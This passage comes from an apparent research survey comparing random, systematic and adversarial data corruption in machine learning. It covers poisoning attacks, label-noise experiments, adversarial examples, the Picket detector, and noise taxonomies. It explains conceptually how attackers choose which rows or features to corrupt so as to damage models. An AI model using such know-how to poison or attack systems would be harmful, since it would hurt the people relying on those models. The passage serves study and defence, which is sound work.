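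With 10% of the rows corrupted, SAVAGE did far more damage to logistic regression than either attack. At 50%, the attacks did nearly as much damage as SAVAGE. They remained much weaker than SAVAGE against the neural network, although SAVAGE's results there varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 at 30% and 50% corruption.

An AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank low earners above high earners. Deleting feature values can cause this if the deletions depend on the label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people have a degree, and 200 of them earn a high income, compared with 50 of the other 600. If the degree entries of 180 high earners are then deleted, and the cleaning software fills the gaps with the most common answer, "no degree", the records will show 220 people with degrees, of whom 20 (9%) are high earners, and 780 without, of whom 230 (29%) are. A model trained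 on these records will predict that people with degrees earn less.

If 180 random entries disappear instead, about 72 of them belong to people with degrees, half of whom are high earners. After the same repair, 50% of the recorded degree holders are high earners, compared with 13% of the others. The gap has narrowed slightly, but degree holders still rank higher. AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so it doesn't change in this example. This helps explain why random corruption of half the rows could leave AUC at 0.85. Accuracy, which Picket's experiments measured, also depends on the model's cutoff between "yes" and "no".

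### Typical errors and searched errors

The two studies' results on systematic noise appear to conflict because the studies measured different things. Picket's experiments measured the average effect of errors that did not depend on the label, while SAVAGE searched for the most harmful errors and could use the label to find them.

In an experiment by Zhu, Xu and colleagues, searching for a harmful corruption pattern did much more damage than drawing structured patterns at random. They corrupted half the rows, repaired the data with BoostClean and trained a logistic regression model. Its AUC was 0.85 with purely random corruption, 0.81 with the worst of 100 randomly drawn structured patterns, and 0.46 with the pattern found by the full search.

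Dependence on the label seems necessary for the greatest damage, but it isn't enough. To save time, SAVAGE searches only patterns that depend on both the label and the value to be deleted. On the employee data, this rule excluded more than two thirds of the possible dependency graphs but none of the 16 most harmful. Of the 1,769 remaining graphs, 1,250 lowered AUC by less than 0.08.

The datasets also differed in a way that may have made SAVAGE's task easier. Zhu, Xu and colleagues list only three columns for their version of the Adult data, while Picket's version has 14 features. When a model has few features, losing information from one matters more.

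### Why the poisoning attacks did worse

An attacker with the same access could copy any pattern that SAVAGE finds, so the worst possible attack must do at least as much damage as the worst systematic error. The experiment shows only that two attacks do much less damage than the worst possible attack, and Zhu, Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons for this.

Poisoning methods often pick rows at random and focus on how to modify them, whereas SAVAGE focuses on whose records to damage. In the degree example, deletion is a crude change, but it reverses the model's result because it affects only high earners with degrees.

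The attacks also rely on gradients, which show how a small change in the data would change the trained model. Data cleaning can break this calculation. For example, when software fills in a missing value with the most common answer, a tiny change in the data usually has no effect on the value filled in but occasionally switches it to a different one. Most poisoning methods don't account for such steps. SAVAGE needs no gradients because it uses only the final score.

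Being restricted to feature values also weakened the attacks, because they couldn't add records or change labels, which Zhu, Xu and colleagues found more harmful than missing values in their other tests. In Picket's experiments, the back-gradient method could add complete poisoned records to the training set, and in the unfiltered runs no cleaning system altered them before training.

SAVAGE's search scores every candidate on the test data, which a real attacker might be unable to do, so some of the measured damage could be specific to that test set. This effect is probably small in the Adult data, which covers 45,000 people, but it could matter more in a dataset with a few hundred records.

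In a separate test, Zhu, Xu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with an attack that adds mislabeled records to one group, such as people in one occupation, to make the model worse for that group. They chose 20 groups at random and let SAVAGE introduce as many label errors as the group attack did. In more than 90% of cases, SAVAGE lowered the group's AUC by over twice as much as the group attack. The group attack always corrupted the group it was meant to harm, but the most damaging errors were often in other groups. This can happen because a model applies much of what it learns from one group to others.

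### Closer comparisons of random and systematic errors

Some newer studies better isolate the difference between random and systematic errors, but they don't include poisoning. Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, trained a neural network to outline three structures in 500 ultrasound images of the heart. They corrupted the same shares of the training outlines with either random or systematic errors. In the random version, each structure was equally likely to have an error. In the systematic version, the same structure was always incomplete, outlines were always too small, or one structure always carried another's label.

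Random errors had surprisingly little effect. Systematic errors did more damage, especially when outlines were too small or labels were merged. Even then, the network still performed well with up to half of the training images affected. Random errors made some outlines too large and others too small, so they could partly cancel, but a network trained on outlines that are always too small learns the wrong boundary.

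The errors differed in size, which Islam and colleagues measured by how well the corrupted labels overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For incomplete and distorted outlines, the systematic errors were larger, so size may explain part of the difference in harm. For merged labels, the systematic errors were smaller, with an overlap of 0.74 compared with 0.53 for random errors, but still did more harm. This is stronger evidence that their consistency mattered.

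*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) made a similar comparison with wrong labels on short texts in 12 topics. The wrong labels were either scattered over all the other topics or concentrated, so that all the mislabelled texts in a topic got the label of one similar topic. For example, mislabelled questions about logging in were all labelled as questions about passwords. With 20% of labels wrong, a fine-tuned language model lost 3.4 points of accuracy with scattered errors and 7.4 with concentrated ones. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies lost 6.9 and 10.1 points. With 40% wrong, the simpler classifier lost 19.5 and 35.1 points.

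The frequency of the most common wrong label explains the gap. If 40% of a topic's labels are wrong and scattered over 11 other topics, the correct label has 60% and each wrong label has under 4%. If all the errors use the same wrong label, that label has 40%, and a modest excess of errors among similar texts is enough for it to outnumber the correct one. The results at 20% are less certain for the fine-tuned model, which had one run per setting and 270 test texts, so a difference of 4 points is about 11 texts. The experiment also used the wrong topic that models trained on clean data ranked as most likely. Human annotators probably confuse similar topics too, but this choice makes the test harsher than one with an arbitrary wrong topic.

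Systematic label errors also do more damage than evenly spread ones when a model reads the wrong labels as examples without training on them. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested models that choose from a list of options after reading a few labeled examples. With 30% of the example labels wrong, the main model's score fell by 3.9 points when the errors were spread evenly and by 7.0 when they named easily confused options. In a harsher test, giving all the wrong examples the same rival label lowered the score by about 13 points more than spreading them over several labels. Six other models also scored lower with a single rival label, by 2.8 to 10.1 points on new test items.

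However, consistency alone doesn't make an error harmful. The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* tolerated a shift in all their training ratings because they learned the thresholds between rating levels and could move them to compensate. Moving the thresholds couldn't compensate for random labels.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison has to match the size of each change as well as the share of rows corrupted, and allow every method to change the same parts of the data, whether features, labels or whole records. In Picket, random noise always affected 20% of the Wine records, but the loss in accuracy grew from 0.1 points to 6 as the errors became larger and more frequent within each record.

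The main comparisons in the two studies differed on almost every relevant condition.

| Condition | Picket | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rows | 20% | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| Possible changes | Several feature values per record; complete records for poisoning | Feature values only |
| Choice of rows | By chance for random and systematic noise | By chance for random noise, and often for poisoning; by a searched pattern for SAVAGE |
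| Knowledge of the model | Poisoning only | Both poisoning attacks and SAVAGE |
| Result reported | Average of five runs | Worst of 100 attempts for random noise; worst pattern found for SAVAGE |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |

A method can do more damage with any kind of error if it can choose which rows to corrupt or has knowledge of the model. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise by this ability to choose rows. If only one of two methods can choose its rows and test its effect on the model, the difference in damage partly reflects those advantages. An experiment could separate their effect from that of the error type by giving a poisoning attack and a search for systematic errors the same information and the same number of trial runs.

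The test data must also be clean. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) added systematic labeling errors to a training set and repeated the same errors in the data used to check the model. The model appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong, because it was scored against the same errors it had learned. Random errors don't inflate the score this way, because a model can't predict them. A test set with the same faults as the training set would therefore make systematic noise look less harmful than random noise.

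A comparison has to report either the average result or the worst result, and the same one for every type of noise. The choice hardly matters for random noise in the SAVAGE experiments, where even the worst of 100 attempts left AUC at 0.85. It can decide where systematic errors rank, because most error patterns do little damage but a few do severe damage. An average is harder to define for adversarial noise because it would depend on which attackers the experimenter includes and what skills and access they have.

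## What each kind does to a model already in use, and how it is caught

A model in use answers one query at a time, so an error in one query can't cancel an error in another. Random errors can still cancel within a single query if it has many features. An attacker prevents this cancellation by choosing the direction of every change.

### Why direction matters

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Suppose the classifier has 10,000 features, such as the pixels of a small grayscale image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If an input has a score of 1, an error that lowers the score by more than 1 flips the answer.

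An attacker who knows the weights can subtract 0.01 from every feature with a positive weight and add 0.01 to the rest. Each change lowers the score by 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1, which brings the query to the decision boundary. The whole change has a Euclidean length of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.

If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the change still has length 1, but its effects on the score largely cancel. The score typically moves by 0.0001 × √10,000, or 0.01. For the score to typically move by 1, each feature would have to change by 1 instead of 0.01, making the random change 100 times as long as the attack. Even then, only about 16% of random changes would flip the answer, because half of them raise the score and many of the others lower it too little.

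The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of features. For the factory's three features, the factor is only about 1.7, so in records with few features a random error can be almost as dangerous as an attack of the same size.

A systematic fault also has a direction, but nobody chose that direction to do harm. Adding 0.01 to every feature leaves the score unchanged if the positive and negative weights balance, but lowers it as much as the attack does if all the weights are negative. The score shifts by the same amount for every query, so a fault that lowers it by 1 flips the answer to every query that scored between 0 and 1.

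Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root rule also holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is nearly flat around the query. They also found that an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of d needs a change √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With 100 of 10,000 directions, the change has to be only 10 times as long, so noise can be mostly random and still be dangerous.

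They tested this on image networks of the time, with 1,000 images each. For values of m down to a hundredth of d, the average length needed was at most 10% above the prediction. In a separate demonstration, they changed a network's answer by adding a pattern too faint to see, made only of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

### Faults that repeat on every query

Suppose the factory's model has learned that machines above 90 degrees Celsius tend to fail, and an engineer installs a new thermometer that reports Fahrenheit. The reading for a machine at 70 degrees Celsius is now 158, and the model predicts failure for nearly every machine. A sensor that drifts upward causes false predictions of failure more gradually, at first only for machines just below the threshold and later for cooler ones too.

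Sensor jitter of half a degree matters only for machines very close to 90 degrees. It causes false alarms and missed failures, and a second reading often corrects them.

A systematic fault is easy to find in a batch of queries because it repeats. If all of a day's temperatures are far above the previous day's, the thermometer is probably faulty. Industrial data-validation systems check batches this way, but Liu and colleagues doubt that they can judge a single query as it arrives. A single reading of 158 could be correct, for example if the machine is on fire.

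Developers who know which faults to expect can include them in the training data. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, using CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted with random noise, randomly blackened or whitened pixels, or blur. They trained each network ten times at each setting. Corrupting 10% of the training images recovered much of the performance lost when every test image was corrupted, and only slightly reduced performance on clean images. Corrupting more of the training images brought little further improvement.

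Training a model on data with one kind of fault often improves its accuracy only on that fault. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that training on blurred images made almost no difference to accuracy on noisy ones, and vice versa. Such training can also reduce accuracy on other faults. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ImageNet photographs with random noise added. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on noisy images from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered accuracy on foggy images from 60.0% to 54.0%.

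### How well image classifiers cope

Recent image classifiers lose little accuracy to random noise, somewhat more to blur, and much more to deliberate attacks. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers built on two widely used models, Meta's DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP, with nine common kinds of image change at a range of strengths. The table shows some of its ImageNet results, along with results for classifiers trained to resist attacks. The attacks could change each color value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, which is hard to see.

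| Corruption of the image | Classifier | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | DINOv2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| Changed contrast | DINOv2 | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| Out-of-focus blur | DINOv2 | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| Random noise | CLIP | 68.4 | 66.0 |
| Blur as if through frosted glass | CLIP | 68.4 | 59.0 |
| Attack | Swin-L, trained to resist attacks | 79.7 | 62.3 |
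| Attack | Average of 30 models trained to resist attacks | 73.1 | 46.7 |

The Swin-L result comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), and the average comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The table is not a controlled comparison, because the classifiers differ from row to row. But even with the advantage of special training, the attacked models lost far more accuracy to nearly invisible changes than the others lost to plainly visible ones.

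Accuracy under common corruptions is still improving. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error score of 19.6 on a standard set of corrupted ImageNet pictures, down from 24.1 for DINOv2. That score fell by about 19%, while the error rate on clean pictures fell by only about 9%, from 12.7% to 11.6%, so better recognition in general does not fully explain the gain.

Larger models seem to improve robustness more than larger datasets do. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with random changes, common corruptions, masks, inserted objects and changes of artistic style. They counted how often a change made a model misclassify a picture it had got right. This failure rate was about 3 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and about 13 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. The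 two effects overlap, since larger models also tended to have more training data. The best model, a version of DINOv2, had a failure rate of 10.3%.

Making a model more resistant to attacks lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. The main method is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. Bunzel compared models published up to 2024 from a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same design. On ImageNet, the models trained to resist attacks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attack, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on clean images.

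A model that resists small changes can still be wrong about larger ones. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two attack-resistant classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which classifier was right. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about 50% of the time, but this average is a poor measure of their accuracy, because whenever one of the two was right, the other had to be wrong. Seventeen other attack-resistant models, not used to make the pictures, are a better test. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

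### Do adversarial examples follow from ordinary errors?

Ford and colleagues argued that if an image model sometimes fails under random noise, it should also make errors on images very close to the original. This would explain how an attack can cause an error on an easy picture with an invisible change.

The argument starts with a linear classifier. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every pixel value makes it misclassify a certain image 1% of the time. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation of 0.1. A bell curve goes more than 2.33 standard deviations in one direction 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 0.23 away. In general, the distance is

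−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The nearest error, at a distance of 0.23, is 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is, even though the model classifies 99% of noisy images correctly.

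Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks came close to this prediction, even though neural networks are not linear. For one ImageNet picture, the model classified 0.1% of noisy versions as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

They also used a theorem that limits how far noisy images can be from an error, whatever the model. For a given error rate under random noise, noisy images are farthest from an error when the set of errors has a flat boundary. If a model gets 1% of images wrong under noise of 0.1, at least half of all noisy images must therefore be within 0.23 of an error. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would raise that distance only to 0.48.

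Adversarial training also made models more robust to random noise, and training on random noise made them moderately more resistant to attacks. Several published defenses that later turned out not to work had also failed to improve accuracy under random noise. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing any new defense on random noise first, since this takes little compute.

The connection has limits. The theorem applies to images that are already noisy, and for clean images the argument depends on the boundary being nearly flat. Ford and colleagues found a model for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks but was no better at handling noise. The link to other corruptions is weaker. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained model was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

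Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an image task for which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, the model's ordinary test errors were mostly on hard cases near that boundary, but attacks could cause obvious mistakes almost anywhere. Errors on clean data therefore can't explain the attacks. When they allowed only attacks that produced images the task itself could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and training on random noise had a similar effect. Most of the adversarial errors therefore came from inputs slightly outside the range of the training data, which is also where random noise puts an image.

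### Which queries a detector should catch

Many corrupted queries do no harm. If a machine's true temperature is 70 degrees and the thermometer reads 75, a model with a threshold of 90 still gives the right answer. The Picket system therefore looks for victim samples, which Liu and colleagues define as corrupted queries that the model answers wrongly but would have answered correctly without the corruption. In symbols, if x is the recorded query, x* its clean version, y the true answer and f the model, then f(x*) = y but f(x) ≠ y. The definition leaves out clean queries that the model gets wrong.

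Whether a query is a victim depends on the model. If the thermometer reads 95 instead of 70, a model with a threshold of 90 gives the wrong answer and a model with a threshold of 100 does not. A detector that uses only the data would treat the query the same way in both cases. But the detector needs to use the data too, because 95 degrees might be correct. The reading is more suspicious if the machine is new and hardly vibrates than if the machine is old and shaking.

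Picket models the data with a network that hides each field of a record in turn and predicts it from the others. The error of each prediction, called the reconstruction loss, measures how badly that field fits the rest of the record. A detector then receives the query's features and all of these losses. A filter for training data can't use information about the finished model, because that model doesn't exist yet.

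To train the detector, Picket adds artificial noise to records that the model classifies correctly and checks whether the classification changes. This produces examples of victims, where it changes, and of harmless corruption, where it doesn't, without manual labelling. Half of the detector's training examples are victims, a quarter are corrupted but still classified correctly, and a quarter are clean.

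Picket trains a separate detector for each answer the model can give. When the factory's model wrongly answers "will fail", the error has probably made the machine look too hot, and when it wrongly answers "will not fail", the machine probably looks too cool. The detectors are simple linear classifiers, so a single one could not treat a high temperature as suspicious after "will fail" and reassuring after "will not fail".

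Separate detectors did much better than a single detector in the experiments. On the census income data with systematic noise, they had an F1 of 0.849, compared with 0.671 for the single detector. A detector that used only the total reconstruction loss, and not the model, scored 0.720.

### How well Picket catches them

The table shows F1 scores for detecting victims among the inputs to a logistic regression model. It compares Picket with a detector of the same kind that doesn't use the reconstruction losses, and with The Odds Are Odd, a test designed for attacks on images. The random and systematic noise was of medium strength. The attacks moved no feature by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

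| Noise in the query | Dataset | Picket | Features only | The Odds Are Odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Wine | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Random | Adult | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Random | Marketing | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Systematic | Wine | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Systematic | Adult | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Systematic | Marketing | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | Wine | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
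| Adversarial | HTRU2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Picket's scores are similar for all three kinds of noise, except for systematic noise on Wine, where its score fell to 0.60 with a neural network as the model. Another method, which trains the model to recognize outliers as an additional class, scored 0.79 on the same data. A detector that flags every query would score 0.67 if half of the queries were victims. That appears to be the mix in these tests, since several simple methods scored almost exactly 0.67.

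The reconstruction losses usually added only 1 to 4 points, so most of the performance came from the features and from training on the model's own mistakes. The losses helped much more with everyday faults in the Titanic passenger data, such as values ten times too large, missing values recorded as 99999, and typing errors. Picket scored 0.89 on these faults, compared with 0.56 for the features alone.

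A detector with a good F1 in such a test can still raise many false alarms in practice. One that catches 82% of victims and wrongly flags 18% of good queries has an F1 of 0.82 when half of the queries are victims. If only 1% of queries are victims, 10,000 queries include 100 of them. The detector catches 82 of these but also flags 1,782 good queries, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct.

### Why a test built for images fails on tables

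The Odds Are Odd adds random noise to a query and measures how the model's scores change. This works for images because attacks on them are finely tuned, and a little noise tends to undo them. Liu and colleagues say the method failed on tables because the models were simple and much of the noise was not adversarial.

In a linear model with a list of weights w, adding noise u to a query x changes the score from w·x to w·x + w·u. The change, w·u, does not depend on x, so the added noise changes the score of an attacked query by exactly as much as that of a clean one. This explains why the test did poorly with logistic regression even when the noise in the data was adversarial. It did no better with a neural network on HTRU2, where it scored 0.29 and Picket scored 0.92.

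### The cost of not knowing the noise in advance

The designer of a detector rarely knows what noise will occur in use. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Picket's detectors on a mixture of random noise of several strengths and a simple one-step attack, then tested them on other kinds of noise, including a stronger attack of 100 steps. To measure how much worse detectors perform when the noise isn't known in advance, they also trained some on exactly the noise used in the test.

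| Noise in the query | Model | Trained on the mixture | Trained on the exact noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Wine) | Logistic regression | 0.820 | 0.865 |
| Adversarial (Wine) | Support vector machine | 0.829 | 0.881 |
| Adversarial (Wine) | Neural network | 0.744 | 0.779 |
| Systematic (Adult) | Logistic regression | 0.850 | 0.837 |
| Random (Marketing) | Logistic regression | 0.855 | 0.854 |

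Knowing the noise in advance made no real difference for random noise and did not help with systematic noise, even though the mixture contained no systematic errors. Under attack, results were 3 to 5 points worse when the noise was not known in advance. This loss is modest, but the attack targeted only the model, and an attacker who also knew about the detector could look for changes that fool both.

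## Whether corruption should be classed by its cause or by its effect

Picket's detectors caught systematic errors without having trained on any, so a defender may not always need to know which kind of noise is present, which raises the question of what classifying noise is for. Security specialists sort failures by cause, and above all by whether somebody intended them, because the cause determines who has to respond and whether the source will adapt. Some learning theorists sort corruption by how it changes the distribution of the data, since it affects a learning algorithm only through that distribution. Liu and colleagues mix the two approaches, defining random and systematic noise by how the errors behave and adversarial noise by the attacker's intent.

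### Sorting by cause

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a guide from Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to change the model's answers, learn its private training data or steal its algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The guide lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones, and noise in an image appears on both lists. It is a perturbation attack if an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a model changes its reading from normal to abnormal, but a "common corruption" if the model simply can't handle noisy images.

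The division is meant to help people decide what to do. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote for software developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers, and revised the guide after working with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. Microsoft then changed its development process, and its engineers now use a threat model to work out how someone might attack a machine learning system before they deploy it. Its security staff also have a standard procedure for classifying the weaknesses they find. These measures do little about accidental corruption, such as errors from a scanner that needs servicing.

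Intent also matters in law, because someone can attack a model without breaking into anything. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that poisoning and perturbation attacks need no special privileges. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, so anyone with an account could corrupt it. The attackers did technically the same thing as ordinary users, and the main difference was their purpose.

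NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers only intentional attacks. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An earlier draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), also left out design flaws and biased data, but it listed the consequences of an attack separately from the attack itself because the outcome may not be what the attacker intended.

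Sorting attacks by goal has a practical drawback, because one method can serve several goals. Backdoor poisoning, for instance, appears in NIST's index under both integrity violations and privacy compromises. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) argues that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use, and offers a simpler one. A defender who finds a batch of planted records may also not know their purpose.

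The best argument for sorting by cause is that some sources of corruption adapt when their errors are corrected. Suppose again that 480 of one supplier's 800 machines have the wrong label. A technician may have misread the error codes, or the supplier may have paid the technician to falsify the labels, and the records would be the same either way. Training the technician fixes an honest mistake, but a dishonest supplier may respond to the corrected labels by tampering with the vibration readings instead.

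### Sorting by effect

Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2026), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, describe corruption without mentioning its source. Their main tool is the Markov kernel, which for simple data is a table giving the probability of recording each possible value for each true value. In one of their examples, a true 1 becomes 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays 1, while a true 0 becomes 1 with probability 0.5. If 40% of the true values are 1, the share of recorded 1s is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 58%.

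Models that predict whether someone will commit another crime are trained on records of who was rearrested, so people who reoffend without getting caught have the wrong label. Iacovissi and colleagues assume, for illustration, that half of the Black people and half of the white people in the data reoffend, that the police miss 10% of the Black reoffenders and 20% of the white ones, and that nobody is wrongly arrested. The recorded rates are then 45% for Black people and 40% for white people, and a model trained on these records will learn a difference between the groups that doesn't exist.

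The framework sorts kernels by what the chance of an error depends on and by what the error changes. The table shows where some familiar kinds of noise belong.

| Kind of noise | The chance of an error depends on | The error changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Nothing | The label |
| Class-conditional noise | The true label | The label |
| Instance-dependent noise | The features | The label |
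| Instance- and label-dependent noise | The features and the true label | The label |
| Attribute noise | The features | The features |
| Adversarial noise | The features and the true label | The features |

The rearrest example belongs in the fourth row. The last row covers attacks on a model's inputs, but it would also cover a sensor that happens to read low on machines that are about to fail. Iacovissi and colleagues mention an adversary who means to change the model's answer in their verbal description of adversarial noise, but the kernel does not represent that intention.

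An attacker will usually alter a query differently depending on the target model, so each model gets its own kernel. A kernel that describes what the attacker did to one model can't predict what the attacker will do once the developer replaces that model.

Unlike a list of known attacks and accidents, the framework is guaranteed to cover every possible change from one distribution to another. Iacovissi and colleagues prove that there are seven basic ways to combine a change to the features with a change to the labels, and that every other change belongs to a separate category for corruption that doesn't split up in this way.

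However, a kernel that produces the right distribution may still misdescribe what happened. Suppose the computer error that removes female patients from a hospital's records deletes half of the 500 women and none of the 500 men. Women then make up a third of the remaining 750 patients. A kernel can't delete anything, because every record has to become some record. It could produce the same proportions only by changing records, for example by turning a third of the women into men. Iacovissi and colleagues show more generally that this kind of selection bias, in its classical definition, can be represented by a kernel but doesn't act like one. The difference affects the repair, because a hospital that knows about the deletions can count each remaining woman twice and has no reason to look for women recorded as men.

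### Why label errors and feature errors need different repairs

Training chooses from a set of rules using a loss function, which sets the penalty for each wrong answer. The main finding of Iacovissi and colleagues is that learning from corrupted labels is equivalent to learning from clean labels with a different loss function and the same set of rules, while corrupted features also change the set of rules.

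Random label flips are the simplest case. At a noise rate of 0.2, training on the noisy labels is equivalent to training on clean labels with a loss of 0.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one, because those are the probabilities that each answer disagrees with the recorded label. The flips don't change the set of rules available to the learner.

Now suppose the labels are correct but the thermometer has random errors, typically of 5 degrees. A rule that predicts failure whenever the reading is above 90 degrees no longer has a sharp cutoff in the true temperature. It predicts failure for 16% of machines that are truly at 85 degrees, 50% at 90 and 84% at 95. Moving the threshold shifts this gradual rise to other temperatures but can't turn it into a sharp cutoff.

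If the kernel is known, a fairly simple remedy for label noise is therefore to adjust the loss function to undo the noise's effect. At a noise rate of 0.2, a developer can assign a loss of 4/3 when a prediction disagrees with the recorded label and −1/3 when it agrees. The average loss is then 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0 for a correct prediction and 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 for a wrong one, the same as with clean labels. Iacovissi and colleagues note that the negative losses can cause problems in training. Their method avoids negative losses by using Bayes' rule to work out how likely each true value is, given the recorded one, but it requires knowing the clean distribution.

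The same remedy can fail for features. Suppose the thermometer reads 15 degrees low, so two machines with readings of 60 and 80 are really at 75 and 95. The rule with a threshold of 90 gives the answer "will not fail" for both readings, but it would give different answers at the true temperatures, so the two machines need different penalties. An ordinary loss function depends only on the answer and the label, so it can't distinguish between the machines. Iacovissi and colleagues make the same argument with a small neural network that gives the same answer for a range of inputs. They conclude that the corrected loss must also depend on the rule itself, and that this makes it much more complicated. They present their formulas as evidence of this difficulty, not as a practical tool.

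This negative result applies to loss functions, not to repair in general. An engineer who knows that the thermometer reads 15 degrees low can add 15 to every reading, because a constant error is reversible. This wouldn't work for jitter. So the distinction between random and systematic errors still matters to the engineer, even though the framework treats both faults as attribute noise.

The results also assume a known kernel and unlimited data. They compare the structure of different corruptions, not how much harm each does.

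### Errors that depend on the data but strike by chance

Liu and colleagues define random noise as noise that doesn't depend on the data, and systematic noise as noise that depends on the data and repeats. Many errors fit neither definition because they depend on the data but don't repeat. Suppose a thermometer has a 30% chance of failing to record whenever a machine is above 90 degrees. Nobody can predict which hot machines will lose their readings, and the gaps would differ on another day.

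A fault that deletes readings at random can still bias an average. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 machines run at 100 degrees and the rest at 60, so the true average is 64. If about 300 of the hot machines lose their readings, the average of the remaining ones is 62.9. It would still be 62.9 with a million machines in the same proportions, because a larger sample evens out the luck of which machines lose their readings but not the difference in loss rates between hot and cool machines. For estimating the average, the fault is therefore systematic, even though each gap is random.

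The random numbers in the dependency graphs of *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* work the same way, so running the same corruption process twice can damage different rows.

Statisticians avoid the problem by classing errors only by what their probability depends on. Rubin classed missing data this way, and Frénay and Verleysen adapted his classes to wrong labels in a 2014 survey. Label noise is "completely at random" if every label has the same chance of being wrong, "at random" if the chance depends on the true label, and "not at random" if it also depends on the features. Diochnos uses these classes to organize the noise models of learning theory.

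The names are confusing, because noise "at random" can still bias a model. Suppose a technician misses 30% of failures at random but never reports a false one. If 60% of one type of machine fail, only 42% are recorded as failing, and a model that predicts the more common outcome will predict that these machines won't fail. The same happens to every type with a true failure rate between 50% and about 71%. An engineer who knows the miss rate can correct for this by predicting failure whenever the recorded rate is above 35%.

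### Massart noise

Massart noise partly fits all three of Liu and colleagues' kinds of noise. Each label flips by chance, as in random noise. The flip rate can differ from case to case, as in systematic noise, but it stays below a fixed ceiling that is less than one half. In the theory, an adversary may choose the rates.

Under the ceiling, the right label is always more likely than the wrong one, so a perfect rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. But when an imperfect rule is wrong about a machine whose label flips with probability η, the mistake raises its expected disagreements by only 1 − 2η, so mistakes on noisy cases count less than mistakes on clean ones.

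Suppose rule A is wrong about 5% of machines and rule B is wrong about a different 20%. If every label flips with probability 0.4, A's mistakes add 1 percentage point to its rate of disagreement with the labels and B's add 4, so A looks better. If an adversary then removes all the noise from the machines A gets wrong, without adding any wrong labels, A's mistakes add 5 points and B's still add 4, so B looks better even though it is the worse rule.

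Flipped labels don't mislead an algorithm that can find a perfect rule. But often no perfect rule is available, or finding one takes too long, and then the guarantee for equal flip rates no longer applies. A developer can't conclude that errors are harmless just because every flip is random or the total number of errors is small.

### Adversarial errors without an adversary

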